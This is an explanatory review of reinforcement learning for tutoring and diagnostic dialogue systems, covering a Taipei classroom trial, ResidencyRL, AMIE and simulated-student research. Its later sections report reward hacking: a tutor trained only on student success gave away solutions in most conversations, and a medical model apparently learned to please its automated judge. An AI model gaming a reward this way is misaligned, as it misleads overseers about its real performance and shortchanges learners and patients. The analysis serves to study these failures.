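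The policy hadn't settled by the end of the first study. It had changed 28 times, each time based on about ten children, and a group that happens to start with high scores can make a good policy look bad. The final policy gave more direct hints to children who had done well on the first test, and more guiding questions to those who had done badly or were anxious about mathematics. A teacher might well have guessed the opposite for the weakest children. The researchers suggest that beginners need to work out more of the problem themselves, but with so few children the pattern could also be an accident of training.

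### A simulated student who never forgets

In *PedagoReLearn* (Hallmark, 2026), an RL tutor teaches a simulated student with a perfect memory, so the student's mastery of each concept, scored from 0 to 3, never falls. At each step, the tutor can teach, give a quiz or review earlier material. It loses one point per step and another 0.2 for a wrong quiz answer. It gains one point for a correct answer and 500 when the student has mastered every concept.

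After 2,000 practice runs, the program brought the student to full mastery in about 25 or 26 steps, depending on how much detail the state contained. A fixed cycle of teaching, quiz and review took 37.33 steps. The program used quizzes for 36.1 to 38.6 per cent of its actions, compared with a third in the fixed cycle, and gave less review. Hallmark attributes this to the reward, which is given immediately for a correct answer but never for remembering.

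The tilt towards quizzes is small. In runs of this length, it comes to nine or ten quizzes, whereas the longer fixed cycle gave about 12. The exact percentages deserve little weight because some of the figures are puzzling. A tutor that chose at random took exactly as long as the fixed cycle, with no variation between runs, and the trained program's average reward was about 125, although reaching mastery alone should have earned it 500. The underlying problem doesn't depend on the exact percentages. A student who can't forget gains nothing from review that teaching or a quiz wouldn't provide, so any program that saves steps will learn to skip review.

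The same omission affects programs that teach real people. Bassen and colleagues designed their reward using two kinds of simulated learner, one of which never forgot a skill, and their real learners took the final test at the end of a short course. Suppose a second exercise on vectors raises the chance of a correct answer by 5 percentage points today and by 30 points next month, because it slows forgetting. If the reward subtracts 0.2 for each activity, the exercise is worth 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15 when the test is today, so the program learns to leave it out, but 0.30 − 0.2 = 0.10 when the test is next month, so the program learns to keep it.

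## A randomised trial in ten Taipei high schools

In a 2025 trial in Taipei, an adaptive program used RL to order practice problems for some students, while others received problems in the usual order, from easy to hard. The trial lasted about five months and ended with a paper exam. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that students with the adaptive program scored 0.15 standard deviations (SD) higher.

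The students learned Python programming from ten modules of recorded lectures and practice problems. They could all ask the same chatbot for help, but it was instructed not to give away answers. They could submit solutions as often as they liked, but had to solve each problem before getting the next. For half the students, a program chose whether the next problem would be easy, medium, hard or very hard. Everyone studied the topics in the same order, so the program didn't have to choose between topics that build on each other, a task in which RL had shown no clear advantage.

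### A student in three numbers

Knowledge tracing relies on right and wrong answers, but these students rarely succeeded at the first try and always succeeded in the end. In their POMDP, Chung and colleagues instead track effort, meaning the number of serious attempts a student needs to solve a standard problem. Three numbers describe a student in each module:

- c₁ is the number of extra attempts the student needs at the start.
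- c₂ is the number the student will still need after mastering the module, which sets a ceiling on performance.
- τ is the student's learning speed.

Expected effort E starts at c₁ + c₂. After a problem of difficulty a, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard), it becomes

E(next) = c₂ + (E(now) − c₂) · exp(−τ · (1.2 + a))

Effort therefore falls towards c₂ with every problem, and faster when the problems are harder. The researchers wrote this formula by hand to match patterns in a small pilot study. It does not account for students forgetting what they have learned or giving up.

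A language model measures a student's effort by comparing successive versions of their code and counting the attempts that change how the code works. For example, it counts adding a check that an internet address has four parts, but not adding spaces. This count explained 14 per cent of the variation in learning outcomes, compared with 8 per cent for the number of submissions.

### Updating the estimate

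A *particle filter* keeps a list of possible students, called particles, each with its own c₁, c₂ and τ and a probability of matching the real student. The particles come from students in the pilot or in earlier modules. Before a module begins, another model predicts whether the student will learn quickly or slowly, based partly on a language model's scores for the quality of earlier conversations with the chatbot. This prediction sets the starting probabilities.

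After each problem, the program calculates how likely the observed number of attempts was under each particle and adjusts the particles' probabilities accordingly. It assumes the number of attempts follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with an average of 0.9 · (1 + a) · E(next).

Suppose there are only two particles, a fast learner with τ at 0.5 and a slow one with τ at 0.1, and they are equally likely. For both, c₁ is 4 and c₂ is 1, so they start at five attempts. The student then solves an easy problem in two serious attempts. The predicted average was 2.9 attempts for the fast learner and 4.1 for the slow one. The chance of exactly two is 0.233 for the fast learner and 0.140 for the slow one, so the probability that the student is fast rises from 50 per cent to 0.233 / (0.233 + 0.140), or 62.5 per cent.

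### Choosing the next problem

The reward depends on how much of the initial extra effort remains, which is (E − c₂)/c₁. The researchers decided that a student should get easy problems while this share is above 0.6, medium ones once it falls to 0.6, hard ones at 0.4 and very hard ones at 0.2. A problem at the right level earns one point, and the reward falls by a quarter of a point for each level the problem is too easy or too hard.

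In the example, the share is now 0.55 for the fast learner, who should get a medium problem, and 0.89 for the slow one, who should get another easy one. The immediate rewards are:

| Next problem | If the student is fast | If the student is slow | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Medium | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Hard | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Very hard | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

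A program that considered only the next problem would choose medium. But Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers, explains in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* that students either stayed at the same level or moved up. If the program can't go back to easy problems, a slow learner who gets a medium problem now will find both it and the next one too hard. Suppose the program will have identified the student's type by then. A program that considered both problems would start with easy, which is worth 0.625 × 1.75 + 0.375 × 2 = 1.84 over the two, while starting with medium is worth 0.625 × 2 + 0.375 × 1.5 = 1.81.

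The real program plans ten problems ahead. It runs 50 simulations for each of the four difficulties. Each simulation draws a particle according to its probability, starts with a problem of that difficulty, chooses the later problems by a simple rule and adds up the rewards. The program then gives the student a problem of the difficulty with the highest average total reward, observes the result and plans again.

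### What comes from backgammon

For these simulations, Chung and colleagues cite *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 1996), which first showed the method on backgammon. For each legal move, Tesauro and Galperin's program simulates many games, called *rollouts*, with random dice and an existing backgammon program playing both sides. It then makes the move with the best average result.

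Rollouts made programs play much better. Without them, one simple program lost by an average of 0.52 points a game to TD-Gammon, a strong program trained by self-play. With them, it played about as well as TD-Gammon. For a player that moved at random, rollouts cut the average loss per move from 0.330 to 0.131 points. For slower programs, Tesauro and Galperin stopped each rollout after 7 or 11 steps and used a neural network to estimate the final result. The Taipei program also stops early but doesn't estimate what happens after the tenth problem.

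The Taipei program's method is distantly related to AlphaZero's. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that AlphaZero's design has much in common with TD-Gammon's, and that both resemble model predictive control, the planning method used in artificial pancreases. Chung and colleagues also call their planner model predictive control. But their program has no self-play and no neural network to guide its search, and it doesn't learn from rewards which problems to set. The researchers fixed the reward and the student's assumed response to practice in advance.

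Tesauro and Galperin wrote that their method mainly required being able to simulate the environment. Backgammon can be simulated exactly because its rules and the odds of the dice are known. In Taipei, rollouts could find good problems only for the student described by the formula.

### The planner against deep RL

Before the trial, the researchers compared several methods on simulated students, using pilot data from 27 people for training and 10 for testing. The average reward per problem, out of 1, was:

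| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Planner | 0.942 |
| Planner without the language model's features for predicting learning speed | 0.935 |
| Looking only one problem ahead | 0.931 |
| PPO (deep RL) | 0.898 |
| Fixed order | 0.578 |
| Random order | 0.499 |

The planner beat PPO, but it had an advantage because it planned with the same formula that generated the simulated students, while PPO had to learn from a million practice steps. When trained on the planner's reward, PPO learned to set only the hardest problems, so the researchers changed the penalty for starting with problems that were too hard. The comparison may also not reflect the planner used in the schools, because the simulation's pseudocode chooses the difficulty by a vote among particles instead of by running rollouts.

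The simulation also shows why the fixed order did so badly. Nine of its 15 problems were easy, followed by two at each higher level. Under the researchers' formulas, a fixed order of one easy, two medium, two hard and ten very hard problems would yield about 0.92 for the slowest learner the model allows and 0.93 for the fastest. Most of the planner's advantage could therefore come from moving on to harder problems sooner. The planner chose problems of similar difficulty for both groups of learners, averaging 2.68 for slow learners and 2.76 for fast ones on the scale from 0 to 3.

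### Exam results

The researchers randomly assigned each of the 1,047 enrolled students to the adaptive program or the fixed order. Students wrote the two-hour final exam by hand, without digital devices. The main analysis covers 770 students. Those with the fixed order averaged 31.8 out of 100, and those with the adaptive program averaged 3.6 points more, or 0.156 SD. Adjusting for differences between students gave an effect of 0.150 SD, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.02 to 0.28.

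| Students | Effect (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners in Python | 0.215 | 0.012 |
| Students with prior skill | 0.008 | 0.941 |
| Less selective schools | 0.173 | 0.045 |
| More selective schools | 0.039 | 0.752 |

Adaptive practice seems to have helped beginners but not the other students. However, the difference between the two groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066), and the difference between the types of school could easily be due to chance (p = 0.328).

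### Students left out of the analysis

The researchers excluded 94 students who didn't take the exam and 29 flagged for cheating in one classroom, as they had said they would before the trial. Excluding students who miss the exam can bias a result, since harder practice might drive weaker students away and leave a stronger group behind. The overall exclusion rates show little sign of this, at 26.7 per cent with the fixed order and 26.2 per cent with the adaptive program, although the students who remained in each group could still differ.

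They also excluded 154 final-year students, which their plan had not covered. These students took a faster course, and because of technical delays the adaptive program worked for only about half of it. This is a reasonable explanation, and excluding a whole year group doesn't unbalance the comparison, because a student's year can't depend on the order of the problems. But with these students included, the effect falls to about 0.115 SD and is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level.

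The groups also differed somewhat at the start. In the adaptive group, 43.5 per cent said they had joined mainly to learn skills for the age of AI, compared with 32.0 per cent in the other group. Adjusting for motivation and other characteristics barely changed the result.

### Engagement or harder practice

Students in both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent about three minutes longer on each, according to the Hechinger Report. Practice took the adaptive group about an hour per module and the other group half an hour or less, a difference of at least five hours over ten modules. Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that the gains were "essentially free", which is true of teachers' time but doesn't count the extra hours students spent practising.

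Chung and colleagues attribute the gain to this extra engagement. They estimated how much the adaptive program increased practice time and how strongly practice time was associated with exam scores among otherwise similar students. Combining these estimates gives an effect of 0.193 SD through practice time and −0.031 SD through everything else. The same analysis using the number of attempts gives 0.153 SD through attempts and 0.009 SD through everything else.

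These figures are weaker evidence than the exam result, because nobody randomly assigned students to practise longer. Keen students may practise more and also score higher. The researchers calculate that the estimated effect would disappear if unmeasured influences on practice and on scores had a correlation of about 0.3. They acknowledge that the analysis may not show cause and effect.

The adaptive group may also have practised longer just because its problems were harder on average. In the researchers' model, harder problems take more attempts. The kind of practice may have mattered too. In the paper's examples, an easy problem is a true-or-false statement, a medium one asks the student to correct faulty code, and the two harder levels require a complete program. On the exam, writing programs was worth 53 of the 100 marks and true-or-false questions 12. If the fixed order in the schools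 was as easy as the simulated one, its students spent much of their practice on tasks worth few marks.

The researchers tried to rule out difficulty as the explanation using pilot data from 28 students who had received problems of random difficulty. Each step up in average difficulty was associated with a score 0.42 SD higher (standard error 0.36). This estimate isn't statistically significant, but it is far too imprecise to exclude an effect as large as the one in the trial. A second analysis is better evidence against difficulty as the explanation, because harder problems helped students with Python experience more than beginners, whereas the students who gained in the trial were beginners.

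### Six to nine months of schooling

The paper translates 0.15 SD into six to nine months of schooling. The method comes from *Equivalent Years of Schooling* (Evans and Yuan, 2019), which compared adults' reading scores with their years of education in five low- and middle-income countries and found that each year of school was associated with a gain of 0.15 to 0.21 SD. Chung and colleagues used a higher rate, 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year, which they considered more suitable for Taiwan. A gain of 0.15 SD equals six months of schooling at 0.30 SD a year and nine months at 0.20.

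A year's progress in reading is a poor measure of progress in a first programming course, where beginners may learn quickly. If the five-month course raised their scores by 1 SD, an extra 0.15 SD would equal about three weeks of the course. Angel Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019), from the policy institute RAND, says years-of-learning conversions have "major flaws" and suggests alternatives such as percentiles. Baird and Pane (2019) examine these alternatives in more detail in *Translating Standardized Effects of Education Programs Into More Interpretable Metrics*. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.15 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

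This is still a respectable result for a change that affects only the order of homework. *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (Kraft, 2020) points out that effects that look small by the usual statistical standards are large compared with those of most programs tested in the field. Evans and Yuan cite a review of randomised trials in developing countries that found a median effect of 0.07 SD. However, the Taipei exam covered exactly what the course had taught, so a broader test would probably have shown a smaller effect.

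### Other subjects and other students

Programming suits this method unusually well. A computer can check each solution at once, students can try again without penalty, and each version of the code shows how they are thinking. The researchers could also use a language model to generate about 500 problems, which six people then checked. Much of school mathematics could meet these conditions, but a history essay leaves no such record of attempts, and essay questions are harder to sort into levels of difficulty.

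The incentive may matter even more. Students had volunteered for the course, and those who completed the homework and passed the exam earned a certificate that counted towards university applications. This gave them a strong reason to keep working when a problem was too hard. Without the certificate, a student might have quit, and the model of the student does not include that possibility. The Hechinger Report notes that many participants were highly motivated and had well-educated parents, so the program might work less well for students who have fallen behind at school.

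### Which part of the program helped

The trial had only two groups, so it can't separate the effects of planning ahead, using the language model's signals, and adapting the difficulty by any method. The simulations suggest that the first two added little. Looking ten problems ahead instead of one raised the average reward by 0.011, and the language model's features for predicting learning speed raised it by 0.007. Those features increased the number of correct predictions from 71 to 73 out of 102 test cases. These comparisons don't show the effect on exam scores, because the reward measures only whether a problem was at the level the researchers considered right.

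The result is therefore weak evidence for RL in particular. Chung and colleagues call their method model-based RL, and it does choose actions to maximise a total reward. But the reward did not include exam scores, and no program learned by trial and error which problems teach best. To isolate the effect of planning, a future trial could choose another group's problems with a simple rule based on the same estimates of what students know. It could also test a fixed order that reaches the hard problems sooner, which a school could use without any model of the student.

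## Language models trained on simulated patients and students

The simulated student in the Taipei program consisted of only three numbers and couldn't explain a mistake, and the virtual patients used in insulin research can't describe a symptom. A language model can do both, at least in writing. Several teams have therefore had one language model play the patient or student while they use RL to train another to be the doctor or tutor. This recreates some of the conditions of a game, because the model being trained can practise thousands of conversations, fail without harming anyone and get a score at the end of each one.

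### From a conversation to an update

Each practice conversation starts from a written case or a mathematics problem. The model that plays the patient receives the case, with instructions on what to reveal, and the model in training sees only the patient's messages. When the conversation ends, a third model usually reads the transcript and gives a score.

Many of these projects train the program with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The program holds several conversations about the same case, and each conversation's score is compared with the group's average. Suppose four conversations with one patient score 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. The average is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 0.56. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Training then makes everything the program wrote in the two better conversations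 more likely and everything it wrote in the two worse ones less likely.

A pointless question in the best conversation therefore gets as much credit as the question that revealed the diagnosis. This error should shrink over many conversations, because useful questions will appear more often in the good ones. The method has no tree search and no network to estimate how well a conversation is going before it ends. The simulated patient also stays the same throughout training, so the program may learn to exploit it, as the model in *SPIRAL* did with a fixed opponent.

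### ResidencyRL's patients

Google's *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 invented cases covering 81 common medical complaints. A conversation could run to 60 turns, while earlier RL systems for medical conversation mostly stopped at about 12. The model could make up to eight tool calls, for example to submit a diagnosis, an urgency level or a treatment plan.

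One simulated patient, Wendi, is 33 and has swollen lips. Two weeks ago she started taking lisinopril for high blood pressure, which can cause dangerous swelling. Her instructions make her polite but terse. She will say that she takes "a blood pressure pill" but name it only if the doctor asks directly. In a published training conversation, the program asked for the pill's name, diagnosed a reaction to lisinopril and sent her to emergency care.

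The example also shows a weakness of the simulated patients, who answer only the first question in a message. The program asked Wendi about allergies and a family history of swelling in the same message, and she mentioned only her penicillin allergy. The program never repeated the question about her family, although it later listed a hereditary form of the swelling as a possible diagnosis.

About 2 per cent of the training mixture consisted of deliberately difficult patients. Some play down the symptoms of a heart attack and resist advice to call an ambulance. At the hardest level, they keep up the deception for several turns and deflect even direct questions.

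### The reward

Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores the conversation and the documents on a scale from 1 to 5 for most items. After converting each score to a number between 0 and 1, the researchers calculate

R = 3 · [ 2/9 · diagnosis + 3/9 · management + 1/9 · (history + communication + documentation + style) ] − penalties

Suppose the program scores 5 for diagnosis, 4 for management and 3 for everything else. These scores become 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and the total is 2.08. If the program invented a symptom, it loses 2 points and keeps 0.08. It loses 3 points for recommending a harmful drug or for missing a warning sign in one of the difficult cases, so either mistake cancels even a perfect score. But the total penalty can't exceed 3, so a second such mistake doesn't lower the score further.

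Conversations lose 0.1 points at 30 turns and a full point at 40. Without this penalty, the program went through long lists of symptoms instead of asking questions that would test a diagnosis. Even with the penalty, the typical conversation grew from about 18 turns to 23 during training.

The simulation ends before any treatment takes effect, so Wendi's swelling never gets better or worse. The judge decides whether the plan was right by comparing it with the case notes. In a diabetes simulation, by contrast, the virtual patient's glucose falls after a dose of insulin.

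### Results on new cases

The researchers tested the program before and after training on 200 ordinary and 200 difficult cases that it had not seen:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good diagnosis (at least 4 out of 5), ordinary cases | 86.4% | 88.4% |
| Good diagnosis, difficult cases | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a warning sign, difficult cases | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Missed an essential question, difficult cases | 65.5% | 43.5% |
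| Took a harmful action, difficult cases | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Set the urgency too low, difficult cases | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The program missed warning signs in 31 per cent fewer of the difficult cases, but it still missed them in nearly a third. It improved most at asking about things it had previously ignored. Its average score for questions about the patient's work, home and habits rose from 1.31 to 2.64 out of 5 in ordinary cases.

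Showing the untrained model five of the best conversations from training raised its score for thorough questioning from 0.40 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 after RL. This supports the claim that RL taught the model more than examples alone could.

All these figures come from the scoring system that supplied the reward, so Liévin and colleagues treat them mainly as evidence that the program learned to raise its reward. They rely on other tests to show that it got better at a doctor's work.

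### Shared blind spots

Gemini models filled every role in training. Gemini 3.5 Flash played the patient and was also the starting point for the doctor, while Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the cases, checked them and graded the results. Suppose Gemini 3.1 Pro has wrongly learned that a drug never causes a rash. It won't write a case in which the drug causes one, so no simulated patient will report it, and when grading it may penalise a doctor who suspects the drug. More training would then reinforce the mistake. The researchers reduced this risk by taking symptoms from DDXPlus, an existing dataset that links symptoms to diseases, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still judged the treatment plans.

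A program can also learn to raise its score from a judge without doing the task better, which is a form of *reward hacking*. *ResidencyRL* contains direct evidence of a bias in automated grading. Clinicians and an automated judge each compared the program's performance before and after training in 97 cases. In the 85 cases where the clinicians preferred the trained version, the judge typically scored it 0.61 points higher on a five-point scale. In the other 12 cases, the judge still typically scored the trained version 0.31 points higher. The gap was larger where clinicians preferred the trained version, so the judge's scores partly reflect clinicians' preferences. However, training against similar judges had probably taught the program to do things that raise judges' scores but that clinicians don't value.

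Liévin and colleagues reply that the program also improved on tests it had not trained for, and that blinded clinicians preferred it. The benchmark results, in per cent, include:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AgentClinic, exam-style cases: correct diagnosis | 81.4 | 85.6 |
| AgentClinic, cases from hospital records: correct diagnosis | 53.5 | 60.0 |
| CRAFT-MD: correct diagnosis after a conversation | 58.1 | 62.8 |
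| AMIE multi-visit cases: management reasoning | 80.1 | 88.4 |
| AMIE multi-visit cases: communication | 83.7 | 92.2 |
| AMIE multi-visit cases: diagnosis and management | 90.4 | 90.7 |

AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD are the more independent tests, because they use different simulated patients from the ones in training and each case has a known diagnosis. The program improved on both, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Its gains in reasoning and communication on the multi-visit cases were highly significant. Those cases were new to the program, but the judge was again Gemini 3.1 Pro, so training had already exposed the program to the judge's preferences. The training reward for management was also partly based on the same benchmark's scoring system.

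The program also did better than the untrained model on 300 cases in oncology, a specialty missing from its training. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the program higher overall in 42.9 per cent of cases and the untrained model higher in 18.6 per cent, with no significant difference in safety. Oncologists who reviewed 100 of the cases found the program's questions more targeted, but criticised it for often asking several at once, which might overwhelm someone who has just learned that they may have cancer.

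The clinicians' comparison is the strongest part of the reply. Board-certified physicians read pairs of conversations without knowing which version had produced each one, and preferred the trained program in 87.6 per cent of the 97 cases. They preferred its information gathering in 90.7 per cent and its diagnostic assessment in 66.0 per cent. On the safety of the treatment plan, they preferred it in 42.3 per cent and called 54.6 per cent a tie. These physicians had no part in the reward, so the improvement can't consist only of exploiting flaws in Gemini's judgments.

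In one case that shows what they valued, a 64-year-old man had twice lost the ability to speak properly that morning, a possible sign of a stroke. The untrained model sent him to hospital after very few questions, then wrote a note with a medical history he had never given. The trained model also sent him to hospital, but first learned that he had diabetes and high blood pressure and that his father had died of a stroke.

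But the physicians compared the program with its own earlier version, so the 87.6 per cent doesn't mean it beat doctors. They also judged conversations with simulated patients and found nearly all of them realistic, but a transcript can look realistic even if a frightened person would have misunderstood the question or stopped answering. A reader may also value thoroughness more than a patient who has to answer 23 messages would. Neither the benchmarks nor the physicians could show whether anyone's health would improve, and the researchers say the program still needs testing with real patients.

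### AMIE and the clinic in Boston

Google has tested a related system with real patients, but trained it differently. Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024) introduced AMIE, built on the language model PaLM 2, in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*. In training, AMIE played the patient, the doctor, a moderator who decided when to stop, and a critic who knew the correct diagnosis. After each conversation, the critic suggested improvements and the doctor tried again with the same patient. The team repeated this twice, then trained AMIE to imitate the improved conversations. Each cycle produced 11,686 of them.

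The researchers call this self-play, but unlike AlphaZero's, it has no winner and no reward that makes successful moves more likely. AMIE learned from the simulated conversations by predicting the next message, as it did from about 89,000 transcripts of real medical visits.

In a randomised comparison, trained actors played 149 patients and consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care doctors by text. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', and specialists rated it higher on 28 of 32 measures. The doctors weren't used to consulting by text, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

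Tu and colleagues then gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' conversations. Its diagnoses from these were about as accurate as those from its own conversations, and both sets were more accurate than the doctors' diagnoses. AMIE's advantage therefore came from interpreting the answers rather than asking better questions. The practice conversations were meant to teach AMIE to interview patients, but the trial gives little evidence that they made it better at interviewing than a doctor. The trial also didn't compare AMIE with a version trained without the practice conversations.

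*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) describes a later version, built on Gemini 1.5 Flash, that was trained first to imitate simulated conversations and then by RL from human and AI feedback.

The version used with real patients had no medical training of either kind. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro "without any domain-specific fine-tuning". They adapted only the model's instructions and its procedure for consultations, partly by testing it on simulated patients.

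At a primary care practice in Boston, 100 patients chatted with this version of AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possibilities in 90 per cent of cases and in its top three in 75 per cent. Blinded reviewers found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their plans, but rated the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

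The study had no control group, and it excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The doctors also received AMIE's transcript and list before the appointment. Seeing them may have improved the doctors' own diagnoses and influenced the final diagnoses in the patients' charts, which the researchers used to check AMIE.

This is good evidence that a language model can safely interview selected patients under supervision, but it isn't evidence for RL on simulated patients, because this version of AMIE wasn't trained that way. Liévin and colleagues mention one RL-trained system, DoctorAgent-RL, whose developers tested its questioning with real patients, but give no results.

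### Tutors that give away the answer

Teaching offers a clearer view of how a reward can go wrong, because researchers can change one part of it at a time. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to tutor another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, in mathematics. The student's mistakes were its own, since the problems were ones it solved at most 60 per cent of the time. After each conversation, the student tried the same problem several times with the whole conversation in view. The reward was

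r = share of correct answers − λ · (1 if a judge rejects the teaching, 0 if not)

A judge could reject a conversation because the tutor had given away the solution or been unhelpful. Suppose a tutor that states the answer gets the student to 80 per cent, while one that asks questions gets it to 50. With λ at zero, telling earns 0.8 and asking earns 0.5. With λ at 0.75, telling earns only 0.05. On 500 new problems, the results were:

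| Tutor | Rise in the student's success (percentage points) | Gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| RL, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| RL, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| RL, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| RL, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

When the reward counted only the student's success, RL turned a tutor that sometimes gave away the solution into one that almost always did. Tutors trained with a low penalty also left the student almost nothing to do, such as answering "2+3=?" at the end. The penalty largely worked, but the researchers had to choose its size, and the student usually solved fewer problems when it was larger. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues did not test the tutor with real students, and they note that real learning should show up in a later test on other problems.

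### A test with the tutor's words hidden

Two of the same researchers tried to fix the measurement itself. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tested the simulated student on a new problem that needed the same method, with the tutor's messages hidden. If the tutor says "multiply by 0.8", that line disappears before the test. If the student works out the step and writes it down, the line stays. The reward is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

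gain = (success after − success before) / (1 − success before)

A student who goes from 40 to 55 per cent has a gain of 0.15 / 0.60, or 0.25. If the tutor says something false or gives away the solution, it receives a fixed penalty instead.

The tutor kept giving away solutions even though hiding its words should have made this pointless. Without the fixed penalty, the smallest tutor gave away the solution in 61 per cent of conversations, compared with 31 per cent with the penalty. The student's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25. The simulated student benefited about equally whether it worked out a solution or copied one into its own messages.

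This is a serious problem for simulated students in general. A language model with fixed parameters doesn't learn from a lesson as a child does. It does better on the test because its context still contains useful text, and copied text helps it as much as text it worked out itself. A child who copies a solution may remember nothing the next day. The simulated gain therefore doesn't show whether a tutor taught the student or just gave it the answer, and the researchers call it a weak instrument for ranking tutors.

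Their largest tutor did well on outside tests. In one collection of lessons, an automated judge preferred the tutor's next message to the human teacher's in 89 per cent of cases, up from 82 per cent before training. In another collection, however, the figure fell from 84 to 82 per cent. The tutor also asked students to justify their answers more than twice as often as before training, although the reward did not explicitly require this.

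But the tutor stopped asking students to work independently, because each practice conversation covered only one problem and working independently helps with later ones. The tutor in *PedagoReLearn* had cut back on review for much the same reason.

The judges' verdicts also depend on how the researchers set up the test. In the 2025 study, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B gave away the solution in 29 per cent of conversations. When Macina and colleagues tested the same model with a different judge and procedure, the figure was 93 per cent. In their test, the published tutor from the 2025 project gave away the solution in 83 per cent of conversations.

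Other teams use more elaborate simulations and rewards. *PEARL* (2026) trains a tutor on simulated students whose behaviour the researchers can control, and uses a judge model to score each conversation on several qualities. This may make it harder for the tutor to raise its score with crude tricks, but the score still comes from a model. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) warns that a program trained on such scores can learn to exploit the judge's errors.

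### Simulated students based on real ones

One way to reduce shared blind spots is to train the simulated student on records of real people. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for chess, English writing and mathematics, first training a model on many students' records and then adapting a copy to each of 60 individuals. In chess, the copies predicted a player's actual move 51 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 can hold a fluent conversation as a weak player, but it doesn't make that player's mistakes. Given a description of the player and examples of their moves, it predicted the actual move only 23 per cent of the time.

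The researchers then used simulated players to train a chess tutor. The tutor saw a real player's bad move and gave advice, the simulated player chose again, and the reward depended on how much the chess program Stockfish preferred the new move. Eight competitive players rated the tutors' advice without knowing which tutor had written it:

| Tutor's training | Free of misleading errors | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
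|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| RL with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| RL with *StudentSim* | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Practising on GPT-5.4 did not make the tutor more accurate, and may have made it slightly less accurate. The advantage of *StudentSim* is harder to interpret because its reward also penalised advice that misdescribed the board and rewarded the intended teaching style. These two additions could explain much of the improvement in accuracy and fit, even if the simulated player contributed little. A fairer comparison would have added similar checks to the reward based on GPT-5.4.

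The simulated players may also be too easy to teach. After reading advice, they switched to the recommended move 91 per cent of the time, which Yang and colleagues count as a strength. But a language model wrote the advice in the chess records, and the "correct" response was the move Stockfish preferred, not what the player did after reading it. A real player might misunderstand or ignore the advice, and a tutor that has practised only on players who nearly always follow advice has had little chance to learn how to respond when that happens.
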